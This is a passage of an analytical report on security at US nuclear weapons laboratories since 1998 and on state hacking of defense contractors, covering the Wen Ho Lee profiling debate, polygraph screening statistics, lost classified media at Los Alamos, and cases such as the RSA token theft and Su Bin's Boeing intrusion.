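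Vrooman spoke out after Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had recommended disciplining him for his part in the investigation, so he had a reason to criticize it. Trulock, who had his own interest in defending it, said race was never a factor.

Bellows found no evidence of racial bias, contradicting two government officials (Gehrke, 2001, *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review*). Bellows attributed the focus on Lee to careless elimination of other suspects and to the suspicion already attached to his name. The Senate Judiciary Committee also called the profiling claims unfounded. Senators Fred Thompson and Joseph Lieberman found that investigators had considered ethnicity only after Lee was the chief suspect, and did so because FBI experts believed that China tried to recruit Chinese American scientists.

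Lee's past conduct explains why he came under suspicion, but not why others with similar access escaped it. Carelessness or bias could explain that, and the public evidence rules out neither. Even if the FBI's experts were right about whom China approached, that would not show that Chinese Americans were more likely to agree to help. Washington, a former acting head of counterintelligence at the Energy Department, knew of no data suggesting that they were.

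The effect on staff is better documented. A task force that Richardson appointed visited department sites and reported in January 2000 that distrust and suspicion were common, and that managers and co-workers questioned some employees' loyalty because of their race. In April 2001 the department's inspector general found no bias, which seemed to contradict the task force, according to *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs* (Glanz, 2001). But the two had examined different things, since the inspector general had not reviewed employment grievances and said in the Department of Energy's *Memorandum for the Secretary* that he could not comment on the general climate they reflected. *Energy Secretary denounces racial profiling* (Government Executive, 2001) reported that the department's ombudsman still heard "strong and continuing allegations" of profiling.

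In May 2001, guards at the department's headquarters refused to admit Representative David Wu, who had come to speak at an Asian American heritage event. They repeatedly asked about his citizenship even though he showed his congressional identification. Wu and another member of Congress requested a GAO review after Chinese employees at Los Alamos complained of being singled out, according to Government Executive's *Report highlights possible discrimination at weapons labs* (2002).

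Such treatment could also harm counterintelligence, which depends on employees' willingness to report what they see. Sylvia Lee had reportedly informed the FBI about Chinese visitors to Los Alamos from 1985 to 1991. Bellows's team nevertheless listed her hosting of Chinese delegations among the reasons to suspect her husband.

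## Security reforms at the weapons laboratories since 1998

Security reforms at the weapons laboratories began in 1998, and Congress is still adding to them. They have changed who runs the laboratories, how employees handle disks and which foreigners may visit. In March 1999, the month Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, President Clinton asked Warren Rudman's advisory panel to examine security across the laboratories. The laboratories' record since then shows more about how well they controlled their secrets than about what foreign spies took.

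### The Rudman panel's diagnosis

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) gave Rudman's panel 90 days to investigate. The panel's members and staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses, visited five sites and read more than 700 documents, many of which were earlier warnings. They found that the Energy Department still had nearly all of the serious security problems it had started with in 1977.

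The panel mainly blamed diffuse authority and a culture that treated security as a nuisance. Until early 1999, Sandia answered to nine security organizations within the department. When panel members asked senior officials whom they reported to, the officials usually said that it depended. Officials and laboratory staff could wait out a secretary who wanted reform, since the next one would probably care less.

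The department had also put money in the wrong places. It cut security spending by about a third in the 1990s, while annual visits to key weapons laboratories from countries it considered sensitive rose from about 500 to more than 1,600. In fiscal year 1997, it spent $2.3 million of a $3.7 million counterintelligence budget. Los Alamos had more than four weapons for every armed guard. In 1986, department inspectors had warned that users at one weapons laboratory could move classified files to the open part of its computer system undetected, which is roughly what Lee later did.

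The panel concluded that the department was "incapable of reforming itself" and that new lines of authority would probably not be enough without a change in attitudes. Its evidence of poor management is strong, because many separate reviews had found the same faults. The panel also contrasted the department with NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a kind of controlled experiment. This is less convincing, because those agencies hold different secrets and the panel gave no comparable count of losses. It also found hard evidence of only sporadic foreign penetrations of the laboratories.

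### Five remedies

The main reforms came from the White House, the energy secretary and Congress:

- In February 1998 Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61, which created an Office of Counterintelligence in the Energy Department. The Rudman panel thought officials had been slow and grudging in complying.
- In 1999 Congress created NNSA to run the weapons program.
- Energy Secretary Bill Richardson required key laboratory employees to take polygraph tests.
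- In June 2000 Richardson ordered tighter control of vaults and encryption of some removable media, such as portable hard drives and disks.
- Officials screened visitors from sensitive countries, and since April 2025 the law has barred most citizens of four countries from nonpublic areas.

The Rudman panel had proposed either a semi-autonomous agency inside the Energy Department or a fully independent one like NASA. Its members disagreed about which was better, and Congress chose the semi-autonomous agency. In principle, a single administrator would be responsible for both the weapons work and its security.

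The new agency, NNSA, at first added to the confusion. By September 2000, security at Los Alamos involved at least five offices at department headquarters, NNSA's own security and counterintelligence offices, its three deputy administrators, several regional offices, the University of California and the laboratory's managers.

### Why polygraphs miss rare spies

A polygraph measures heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Police typically use it on suspects in a specific crime. The Energy Department used it for screening, or testing employees who are not suspected of any particular wrongdoing.

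The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether polygraph screening of employees could work. It based its estimates on 57 studies, most of them of mock crimes. It found that polygraphs distinguish lies from truth much better than chance in such tests, but are almost certainly less accurate when used to screen employees.

Its main example is a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, who take a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1.0. The council thought 0.90 was higher than anyone could expect of real polygraph screening.

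The agency must also choose a threshold, meaning how strong a response counts as failing. The council worked out the results for two choices.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80 percent of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the first threshold, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy the test catches. With the second, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The second threshold classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but an agency that skipped the test and declared everyone loyal would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

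Most employees who fail the test are loyal, because loyal employees far outnumber spies. With the first threshold, 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of loyal employees fail, so a spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee. Before the test, the odds that an employee is a spy are 10 to 9,990, or about 1 to 1,000. Failing the test multiplies those odds by five, to about 1 to 200.

Now suppose that police give the same test, with the same accuracy, to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. The odds of guilt start at 1 to 1, and a failed test raises them to 5 to 1. About 83 percent of the suspects who fail are therefore guilty, compared with half a percent of the employees who fail.

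A slightly better polygraph would not solve this. To catch eight spies with no more than eight false alarms, the test would have to fail fewer than one loyal employee in a thousand, instead of 160 in a thousand.

Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with an imperfect test, but they usually have a more accurate one for the people who test positive. The council noted that security officers have no such second test. They would have to investigate all 1,606 people who failed, and the W-88 inquiry had gone wrong even with a list of only 70 people.

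A trained spy might also pass by learning to control the responses that the polygraph measures. Truthful people may react as if they were lying if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others already believe they are guilty. This was a particular concern at laboratories where Chinese American employees already felt under suspicion.

The National Research Council accepted that polygraphs might deter some spies or prompt admissions, as long as employees believed the tests worked. But because only a small share of employees failed, the council judged that the Energy Department was using a lenient threshold and would miss most spies who did not confess. In October 2006, the department began requiring a specific cause for polygraph screening, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

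### The hard drives missing in 2000

Los Alamos had another scandal within NNSA's first year. The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which finds and disables nuclear devices, kept two laptop hard drives in a vault in X Division, where Lee had worked. Each was about the size of a deck of cards and held data that could help an enemy design a nuclear weapon.

Laboratory employees noticed on May 7, 2000, that the drives were gone. The drives may have been unaccounted for since January. The rules required employees to report the loss within eight hours, but the laboratory's director learned of it only on June 1. On June 16 both drives turned up behind a photocopier, outside the vault but still within the division's secure area.

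Richardson asked former Senator Howard Baker and former Representative Lee Hamilton to find out why. The Rudman panel had already analyzed about 115 reports on the department's security, so *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000) dealt mostly with this incident. Baker and Hamilton never learned who had moved the drives or whether anyone had copied them.

The main problem was that staff had not followed the written rules, which Baker and Hamilton found thorough and perhaps too numerous. Some employees argued that the drives did not count as missing until May 30, when they established that no other laboratory had them. Managers rejected this argument, and Baker and Hamilton thought that anyone who found a three-week delay acceptable either did not understand the rules or did not respect them.

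Responsibility for the team's security was also unclear. Some department officials thought it belonged to the laboratory, while laboratory managers thought it belonged to the department. The laboratory's security staff believed the team was exempt from their usual oversight. The contract assigned responsibility to the University of California, but the former chair of the university's advisory committee on the laboratories did not know this.

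Richardson had tried to fix the confusion in 1999 by appointing a "security czar." Baker and Hamilton thought this could not work because the czar was responsible for security but had no authority over the people doing the work. They wanted security to be part of every manager's job, from the NNSA administrator down.

They also recommended controls such as encrypting drives, putting bar codes on disks and recording who took what from a vault. They argued that a drive holding many secrets needed more protection than the classification of any single document on it would suggest.

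Baker and Hamilton's most urgent concern was morale. FBI agents had questioned staff, and some employees had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers. Baker and Hamilton warned that people who feared prison for a mistake would not report it, and they urged the Department of Energy to drop its "zero tolerance" policy.

### The 2004 shutdown over disks that never existed

In December 2003, Los Alamos stopped some work because it could not find ten classified disks (*10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*, Los Angeles Times). NNSA complained that employees still had not learned to manage classified media.

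The following July, employees reported two more disks missing, and a laser accident partially blinded a student. Laboratory officials said employees had broken rules in both cases and then tried to cover it up. On July 16 the director, Pete Nanos, suspended everything except critical work. The energy secretary then halted work with classified removable media at all the department's sites, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004).

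Investigators eventually established that the two disks had never existed. CBS News' *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed* reported that someone had recorded bar codes for disks that were never made. Bar-coding was one of the controls that Baker and Hamilton had recommended, and here it made a clerical error look like a theft. The laboratory might have discovered the error within weeks, but the Associated Press' *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reported that two employees had falsified an inventory sheet to show that the disks were there.

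Most low-risk work resumed by mid-August, but much of the work with nuclear materials and classified media stayed suspended into the winter. Some explosive tests needed special oversight until May 2005. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that the laboratory estimated the shutdown's cost at $121 million, while NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million. GAO could not calculate the actual cost because the laboratory had not tracked how employees spent their time. The shutdown also delayed work on several warheads, though almost all programs had caught up by the end of September 2005.

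The government paid for nearly all of this because NNSA reimburses the contractor's allowable costs. NNSA disputed $14.3 million of the costs. As a penalty, the Energy Department cut the University of California's annual management fee from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million, the largest such cut it had ever made. The $5.8 million reduction was less than 5 percent of even the lower cost estimate. Four employees lost their jobs and a fifth resigned.

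The shutdown had some benefits. Review teams listed more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, and managers had to resolve over 400 of them before work could restart. The laboratory also counted all its classified removable media. It destroyed about 15,000 items and moved the other 20,000 into 20 central vaults, each with its own security staff. This reduced both the number of items that could be lost and the number of people handling them.

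### The 2006 drug raid

The University of California had run Los Alamos alone since the 1940s. According to GAO, the department decided in 2003 to open the contract to competition, and a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over in June 2006.

Four months later, police investigating drugs at a trailer in Los Alamos found classified documents from the laboratory, some on paper and some on USB drives. Jessica Quintana, a subcontractor's employee who had been scanning old records, said she had taken them home to catch up on work. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received probation. No evidence emerged that she had passed the documents to anyone.

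By then the laboratory had locked up its registered disks, but it had left computer ports open, so an employee could copy files to a personal drive. Police rather than security officers found the files, so detection had again depended on luck. The department proposed fines of $3 million for the university and $300,000 for the new contractor. In January 2007 the energy secretary asked NNSA's administrator, Linton Brooks, to resign, partly because of such lapses.

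### NNSA's record as an institution

In 2014 a panel created by Congress and led by the former Lockheed Martin chief executive Norman Augustine and the retired admiral Richard Mies concluded that NNSA's semi-autonomy had failed. The Energy Department and NNSA had overlapping headquarters staffs, so it was still unclear who was accountable for what. The panel recommended folding the agency back into the department under a stronger secretary.

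Representative Mac Thornberry, who had helped create NNSA, warned the panel against returning to the arrangement that preceded it. According to ExchangeMonitor, he recalled that arrangement as a dysfunctional bureaucracy. He was comparing NNSA with what came before, while Augustine and Mies judged it against what Congress had intended. Congress kept NNSA semi-autonomous.

NNSA has reorganized several times since, most recently in 2022. Its policy does not require managers to check whether the data support a proposed change, according to HSToday's *GAO Calls for Updated Policy at the National Nuclear Security Administration*. The agency has also been short of staff. GAO found that NNSA's planned budget requests through fiscal year 2026 included about 200 fewer federal positions than its own 2020 study had called for.

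The newest findings suggest the shortage now affects security. In October, GAO found that cuts to the federal workforce had reduced oversight of how well sites protect nuclear material. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, reported that NNSA had also lost more staff than it had recently gained. Nuclear material and nuclear secrets need different protections, but both depend on federal staff to check the contractors' work.

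### Two intrusions through commercial software

Hackers have twice reached NNSA in ways that the reforms of 1998 to 2000 did little to prevent. In December 2020, *U.S. nuclear weapons agency hacked by suspected Russians* (Turton, Riley and Jacobs, 2020) reported, citing an unnamed source, that suspected Russian hackers had targeted the Energy Department and NNSA as part of the SolarWinds campaign. The campaign used a corrupted update to a common network management program.

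In July 2025 hackers breached NNSA and hundreds of other victims through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports Microsoft's statement that three Chinese groups had been using flaws in the program since at least July 7. The statement does not show which of the three groups, if any, broke into NNSA.

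An NNSA spokesperson said that the attack began affecting the department on July 18 but that it did little damage because most of its systems used Microsoft's cloud service instead of the vulnerable version, CPO Magazine reported. A person familiar with the breach knew of no loss of classified or sensitive information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025). No public account shows that hackers reached weapons designs in either intrusion.

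Polygraphs, vault logs and visitor checks do not protect against a flaw in office software. The department's small number of vulnerable systems probably limited the damage in 2025. Keeping weapons data on separate networks should also help, but the public evidence does not show whether the hackers tried to reach those networks.

### Scientists who went to China

A foreign government can also hire people who have worked at a laboratory. Strider Technologies' *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) identified at least 162 scientists who worked at Los Alamos and then returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Of these, 98 had been postdoctoral researchers, 49 visiting scholars, and 15 permanent staff. At least one of the permanent staff had a Q clearance, and Chinese government talent programs recruited 13 of them.

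Some returnees later worked on hypersonic missiles, quieter submarines and warheads that penetrate deep underground. One former staff member had received US funding for research related to such warheads. He had also sponsored a Chinese postdoctoral researcher who filed a defense patent on similar technology after returning to China.

Strider sells intelligence on such risks to companies and governments, so it benefits when clients take them seriously. It did not allege that anyone had broken the law. Its count leaves out Chinese scientists who stayed in the United States and contributed to American research, and cannot show how much the returnees learned at Los Alamos rather than elsewhere. The report is good evidence that China recruited from the laboratory, but weak evidence of how much this helped China.

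Congress has responded mainly by restricting visitors. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from nonpublic areas that support NNSA's work. The energy secretary can waive the ban by certifying to Congress 30 days before a visit that it serves national security and will reveal no classified data. The ban does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or international nuclear inspectors. Facilities that also do basic research, such as Livermore's giant laser, can be divided into open and closed areas, according to *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024).

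The Biden administration had objected to the proposed ban, saying that officials already screened visitors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors goes too* (2024). When the ban took effect, Los Alamos also withdrew remote computer access from the people it covered. Research teams could still propose experiments at the lab's neutron science center, but members from the four countries could not take part on site or online, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Communication to the LANSCE User Community*.

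An earlier ban might have kept out many of the 147 postdoctoral researchers and visiting scholars on Strider's list. It probably would not have affected the scientist with the Q clearance, because Q clearance holders are normally US citizens.

Some members of Congress want to go further. In June two senators complained that in fiscal year 2025 the national laboratories had received about 1,900 short visits from Chinese nationals, given them roughly 1,300 long-term research assignments and employed about 2,100, according to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026). These figures cover all the national laboratories, most of which do not design weapons, and include the months before the ban. A bill reported in August would extend the ban to every national laboratory and add Cuba, according to Kredo's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive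 US National Labs* (2026).

### Strict rules or lax practice

Many laboratory scientists have argued that strict rules and threats of prosecution drove away good colleagues and led the rest to hide mistakes. The Rudman panel thought the larger problem was that employees and managers neglected ordinary precautions.

For the years before 1999, the panel's argument is stronger. In the 1970s, classified documents on advanced weapon designs sat on Los Alamos library shelves open to the public. One laboratory gave Q clearances to more than 2,000 people who did not need access to secrets. Polygraphs and FBI raids came later, so they cannot have caused these failures.

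The evidence for concealment is stronger after 1999. An employee told Baker and Hamilton that a regional office had once encouraged staff to report more violations, then "started coming after us" when the numbers rose. Another said he had once been willing to work with security staff but was now too scared to talk to anyone. These comments were anonymous and came from people who resented the investigation, but the late report in 2000 and the false inventory in 2004 are the kind of behavior one would expect from what they described. Investigators have not shown publicly whether fear, laziness or something else led the two employees to falsify the inventory.

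One employee said that Los Alamos had lost half its computing scientists in three years because of the emphasis on punishment. Baker and Hamilton published no staffing figures to confirm this, but they concluded that the laboratory was finding it harder to attract and keep good people. The National Research Council also warned that polygraph screening could deter recruits, though it did not measure how many.

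Lax practice was probably a larger problem than harsh punishment, because it caused the original lapses in 2000 and 2006 and the faulty records in 2004. But harsh punishment can make a small lapse much more harmful by delaying its discovery. Managers can tighten controls without threatening anyone. Los Alamos, for example, destroyed 15,000 disks and other items it no longer needed, which left less for thieves to take or employees to misplace.

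## State hacking of defense contractors

Most of the insiders described so far had to carry papers, film or tapes out of a building. Since about 2003, foreign hackers have copied files from American defense contractors without entering the country, and in much larger quantities. FBI agents found about 300,000 pages in the house of Greg Chung, who had worked at Rockwell and Boeing for decades. A Chinese team that broke into Boeing's network in 2010 claimed to have taken 630,000 files about a single aircraft.

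Evidence on hacking is usually weaker than evidence on insiders, because the hackers live abroad and seldom face trial. Many of the figures come from unnamed officials, the victims or the hackers' boasts. The best-documented case is that of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who helped the Boeing hackers. The FBI obtained the team's emails, and he pleaded guilty.

### How an intrusion usually runs

Hackers first work out which companies hold the information they want and which employees have access to it. They can choose among the hundreds of suppliers in a major weapons program. A small supplier with weak security may hold the same drawing as the company that designed the weapon.

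Hackers most commonly get in by phishing, which means sending an email that seems to come from a colleague or business partner but carries a harmful link or attachment. They can also log in with a stolen password, exploit a software flaw, or enter through a supplier that has a legitimate connection to the target's network.

The first computer the hackers reach rarely holds what they are looking for, so they collect more passwords, move to other machines and make lists of files, while trying to look like ordinary users. Then they copy the files they want to computers in other countries, which hides where the data finally goes.

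In 2011 three Lockheed Martin analysts, Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin, described such an intrusion as a "kill chain," a series of stages that hackers must all complete to succeed. A company can therefore still stop them after they enter its network if it notices them before they copy the files.

### Titan Rain, the Joint Strike Fighter and QinetiQ

Titan Rain was the US government's code name for a series of intrusions that began by 2003. *Time* magazine reported in 2005 that the targets included Lockheed Martin, Sandia, NASA and an Army base in Alabama. Shawn Carpenter, a security analyst at Sandia, traced the hackers to Guangdong province in China and shared his findings with the Army and the FBI. Sandia fired him for it, and a jury later awarded him more than $4 million.

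Tracing an attack to a Chinese province does not show who ordered it. American officials disagreed about whether the Chinese government was responsible, and China denied it. There is no reliable total of what the hackers took. An Air Force general said in 2006 that China had downloaded 10 to 20 terabytes from DoD's unclassified network, but his figure did not describe contractors' losses.

In April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers had copied several terabytes of data about the Joint Strike Fighter, later known as the F-35. According to its unnamed sources, the intrusions dated back to at least 2007, seemed to come from China, and went through the networks of two or three contractors. The hackers had encrypted the data as they removed it, so investigators could not tell exactly what they had taken. DoD kept the most sensitive information on computers with no internet connection.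 Lockheed, the main contractor, said it knew of no loss of classified information.

Muncaster (2013), in *‘Chinese’ attack sucks secrets from US defence contractor*, reported a three-year breach of QinetiQ North America, which made military robots and software. Investigators blamed Comment Crew, a Chinese hacking group that the security company Mandiant had linked to a unit of the Chinese military earlier in 2013.

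The story came from Bloomberg, which relied partly on emails that activists had stolen from a security company working for QinetiQ. Bloomberg reported that hackers spent at least 251 days in one division, entered at least 151 machines and took 20 gigabytes of data. QinetiQ received several warnings from 2007 onward but repeatedly treated related intrusions as isolated incidents. Muncaster described the stolen data as classified, which would make this case unusual.

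### Lockheed Martin and the stolen security tokens

In March 2011 the security company RSA announced that hackers had broken into its network. RSA made SecurID tokens, small devices that display a constantly changing number. Employees of many defense contractors had to enter this number along with a password to log in from outside the office. The hackers got in by sending RSA employees an email with a harmful spreadsheet attached, and they stole information that could help them imitate the tokens.

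Lockheed used the tokens, and on May 21 hackers tried to enter its network with the stolen information. RSA confirmed this in June. Lockheed said it had detected the attack almost immediately and lost no customer, program or employee data. It shut down remote access, reset passwords and replaced its tokens. In 2012 the director of the National Security Agency, Keith Alexander, told a Senate committee that China was responsible for the RSA theft.

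Steve Adegbite, then Lockheed's director of cybersecurity, gave more detail at a conference in 2013. The intruder had valid login details from one of Lockheed's business partners, so the security team at first mistook the intruder for a new employee. The team became suspicious because the user was trying to reach data unrelated to the partner's work. Adegbite admitted that the team had almost missed the intrusion, and he credited the kill chain method with stopping the theft.

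This was a partial success. The hackers logged in, but Lockheed says it detected them early enough to prevent a loss. The attack and its link to RSA are well established, whereas the claim that nothing was lost rests on Lockheed's word. The company had a commercial interest in reassuring customers and promoting its security methods, and it might have missed a theft.

Even if Lockheed's account is complete, few contractors could have done the same. Lockheed had a large team watching its network and already knew about the theft from RSA. A machine shop with 30 employees might have used the same tokens but had no one to notice a business partner opening the wrong folders.

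### How Su Bin's team chose its files

Su Bin, also known as Stephen Su, was a Chinese citizen and Canadian resident who owned Lode-Tech, a small company that dealt in aircraft cable harnesses. His business gave him a reason to meet people at much larger contractors. Sciutto (2019), in *The Shadow War*, quotes Bob Anderson, a former FBI head of counterintelligence, who said Su won them over by telling them he wanted just one system that they could sell to a client, not the whole F-35.

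Su's two partners were officers in the Chinese military, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. Su admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* that the conspiracy had begun in October 2008. It lasted until the spring of 2014. The plea agreement, the sentencing documents and an excerpt from Sciutto's book, The Daily Beast's *The Chinese Businessman Who Conned U.S. Defense Contractors*, show how the team worked:

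1. Su identified targets. In August 2009 he emailed his partners a spreadsheet with contact details for about 80 people working on a new military project. The subject line, "My Cell Phone Number," was a hint that the file's password was Su's own cell phone number.
2. The hackers sent phishing emails to employees of the target company and took control of the computers of those who fell for them.
3. One hacker emailed Su lists of the files he could reach.
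4. Su marked the useful ones. In January 2010 he returned a list of Boeing files that ran to 1,467 pages, with 146 files and folders highlighted in yellow.
5. The hacker copied the files Su had chosen and sent them through computers in several countries to "machine rooms" in Hong Kong and Macao. Couriers carried them into mainland China by hand.
6. Su translated some of the files, and all three men wrote reports on what they had stolen and why it was valuable.

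At sentencing, Su's lawyers argued that the hackers could have managed without him. Prosecutors replied in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) that the hacker could break into a company but relied on Su to know which company to attack and which files to take. The prosecutors' argument is convincing because the hacker had asked Su which files were important and what they were.

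The team addressed some of its reports to the Second Department of the Chinese military's General Staff, which handled intelligence, but it also hoped to sell to state-owned companies. Segal noted in *After a Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Hacking, What's Next* that investigators had found military identification in the emails, but that it was unclear whether officials had directed the group. The evidence that the military was an intended customer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it directed the group.

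### What the Boeing theft cost the thieves

The hackers broke into Boeing's network in January 2010 after months of preparation, according to *Chinese National Denied Bail on Charges of Hacking Boeing Network* (Lemos, 2014). They wanted data on the C-17, a large military transport aircraft. In an August 2012 email quoted by TechCentral.ie, one hacker told the other that the theft had taken a year and cost 2.7 million yuan, or about $425,000 at the time.

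The hackers described Boeing's network as "extremely complex" and protected by firewalls and intrusion detection systems. In a report quoted by Security Affairs, they counted 18 domains and 10,000 computers and said they had found the C-17 files through "painstaking labor and slow groping." They kept moving around inside the network to avoid detection. Boeing's defenses did not prevent the theft, but they seem to have made it slower and more laborious.

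The price was still low compared with the cost of producing the documents. The Air Force colonel in charge of the C-17 program estimated that writing just seven of the stolen manuals would have cost between $1.5 million and $1.9 million. Su's expert, who had not read the manuals, estimated about $742,000, which is also well above what the hackers said they had spent on the whole theft. Neither estimate measures what the manuals were worth to China.

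The hackers had reason to exaggerate the difficulty of the work and how much they stole, because they were writing partly for people who might pay them. Their figures are also inconsistent. The Register's *FBI* (2014) cites a claim of 630,000 files and 65 gigabytes, while the August 2012 email refers to 85 gigabytes and prosecutors later cited a claim of 85,000 files. The hackers said the C-17 files came from a "secret network," but Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) reported no evidence that any of the data was classified.

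The central claim is true, however. The FBI compared a file list in the emails with the files on Boeing's computers, and the two matched in detail.

According to Sciutto, the team had access to Boeing's network for three years before being discovered. The team took elaborate steps to hide the route of the stolen files but carelessly discussed the work partly through free email services such as Gmail, whose records American prosecutors can get with a court order. The team's communications gave investigators much of their evidence, as in the cases of Klaus Fuchs and Thomas Cavanagh.

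Canadian police arrested Su in June 2014. He later agreed to go to the United States, and in March 2016 he pleaded guilty to one conspiracy charge, which carried a maximum sentence of five years. The judge sentenced him to 46 months, whereas Cavanagh, who had tried to sell stealth documents to undercover FBI agents, was sentenced to life. Prosecutors did not indict the two officers, who were in China.

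Anderson told Sciutto that the FBI knew of perhaps 10 percent or less of intrusions like this one. He was well placed to make this estimate, but it can only be a guess.

### The F-22 and F-35 files

Su's team also took information about two stealth fighters. In April 2010 the hacker sent Su photographs of a computer screen showing a training presentation about the launcher that ejects missiles from inside the F-22. EDO, a supplier, had produced the presentation. Its main author, Nicolas DeSimini, told the court that a reader could use its diagrams and descriptions to reverse-engineer much of the work that went into the launcher.

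In May 2012 Su emailed the hacker a flight test plan for the F-35, partly translated into Chinese. Lockheed employees had spent nearly 60,000 hours on the original, which they finished in August 2001. John Korstian, the engineer responsible for the plan, noticed that Su's copy included pictures of a test aircraft that did not exist in 2001. Someone had evidently combined the old text with newer material, but Korstian's statement does not show whether it was Lockheed or the thieves.

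Prosecutors could not say which company had lost every file, because contractors working on the same aircraft shared documents.

EDO had labeled its presentation as proprietary and subject to export controls. Such labels helped prosecutors prove that Su knew he was breaking the law, but they did not stop the theft. They may have helped the thieves promote what they had stolen, since the team noted in some of its reports that the information was export-controlled.

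### The undersea warfare data and the problem of aggregation

In January and February 2018, hackers stole 614 gigabytes from a contractor working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island. The *Washington Post* reported the theft that June, citing unnamed officials who blamed the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The files covered submarine sensors, cryptographic systems in submarine radio rooms, the electronic warfare library of a Navy submarine unit, and a secret project called Sea Dragon. The newspaper's sources also said the data included plans for a supersonic missile that submarines could fire at ships.

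The contractor had kept all this on an unclassified network. Officials told the *Post* that the material was highly sensitive and that, taken together, it could be considered classified. Officials may classify such a collection, but somebody has to notice it first, and an engineer saving one more test result to a shared folder has little reason to ask what the whole folder would reveal.

Investigators saw the same problem in Su's case. Kidwell, a historian for the Air Force's investigative service, writes in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* that much of the stolen information was not classified, sensitive or export-controlled, but that in aggregate it let China reverse-engineer many aircraft components and save time on research and testing. Kidwell does not identify the components, and it is harder to tell whether such thefts gave China better aircraft.

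Aggregation makes it difficult to decide what to protect. If a company protects only the documents that would do serious harm if stolen individually, a thief can still collect all the others, but protecting everything makes routine work with suppliers slow and expensive. Dividing the files among separate systems would help, as Leslie Groves did with blueprints during the Manhattan Project, but engineers want their files in one place because that makes them easier to use, and it also makes them easier to steal.

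### Russian campaigns and the first uses of AI

In February 2022 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that hackers backed by the Russian state had regularly targeted cleared defense contractors since at least January 2020. The hackers guessed or stole passwords, sent phishing emails and exploited known software flaws. In some cases they kept their access for at least six months. They took sensitive but unclassified documents and emails, including export-controlled information. The agencies said this material gave Russia significant insight into American weapons development.

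The three agencies did not identify the companies, so outsiders cannot check how serious the losses were. But the agencies issued the account under their own names, which makes it better evidence than the anonymous briefings behind the 2009 and 2018 stories.

A Russian campaign in 2026 used similar methods in Europe. According to the security company Symantec, APT28, a group tied to Russian military intelligence, attacked a naval shipbuilder, a maker of military aircraft engines and a law enforcement agency (Antoniuk, 2026, *Defense contractors in two NATO allies hacked in recent Russia-linked campaign*). The same group had hacked Democrats during the 2016 US presidential election, according to Starks (2026) in *Russian GRU hackers hit NATO shipbuilder, aircraft engine maker, law enforcement agency*.

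At the shipbuilder, an employee opened a malicious Word document that had arrived by email in July. The hackers explored the network, tried to steal passwords and returned to the same computer repeatedly over the next week. Symantec saw activity in the campaign from July 24 to September 24, but could not tell whether the hackers had access throughout that time.

Chinese hackers have started using AI against American companies. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) reported on one such campaign in November 2026. Three days later, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyze stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks.

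AI could be especially useful for the work Su did. His team needed an aviation expert to read a 1,467-page list, choose 146 items and translate technical English. If an AI model can do this, a hacking team can sort through far more stolen data without such an expert. Collections of minor documents would then become more dangerous, because thieves could more easily work out what they reveal together.

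### What the known cases have in common

The table lists the main cases in the order in which they began.

| Case | Dates | Blamed on | Reported loss | Time in the network | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Rain | From about 2003 | Hackers in China | No reliable total | Unknown | Press, Sandia analyst |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 2007 to about 2009 | Hackers in China | Several terabytes | Unclear, possibly years | Unnamed officials |
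| QinetiQ | 2007 to 2010 | Comment Crew, China | At least 20 gigabytes | At least 251 days in one division | Leaked emails |
| Boeing (Su Bin) | From 2010 | Chinese military officers | 65 or 85 gigabytes on the C-17 | About three years | Hackers' emails, guilty plea |
| Lockheed (after RSA) | May 2011 | China, for the RSA theft | None, according to Lockheed | Brief, according to Lockheed | Lockheed, RSA |
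| Undersea warfare | Early 2018 | Ministry of State Security, China | 614 gigabytes | Unknown | Unnamed officials |
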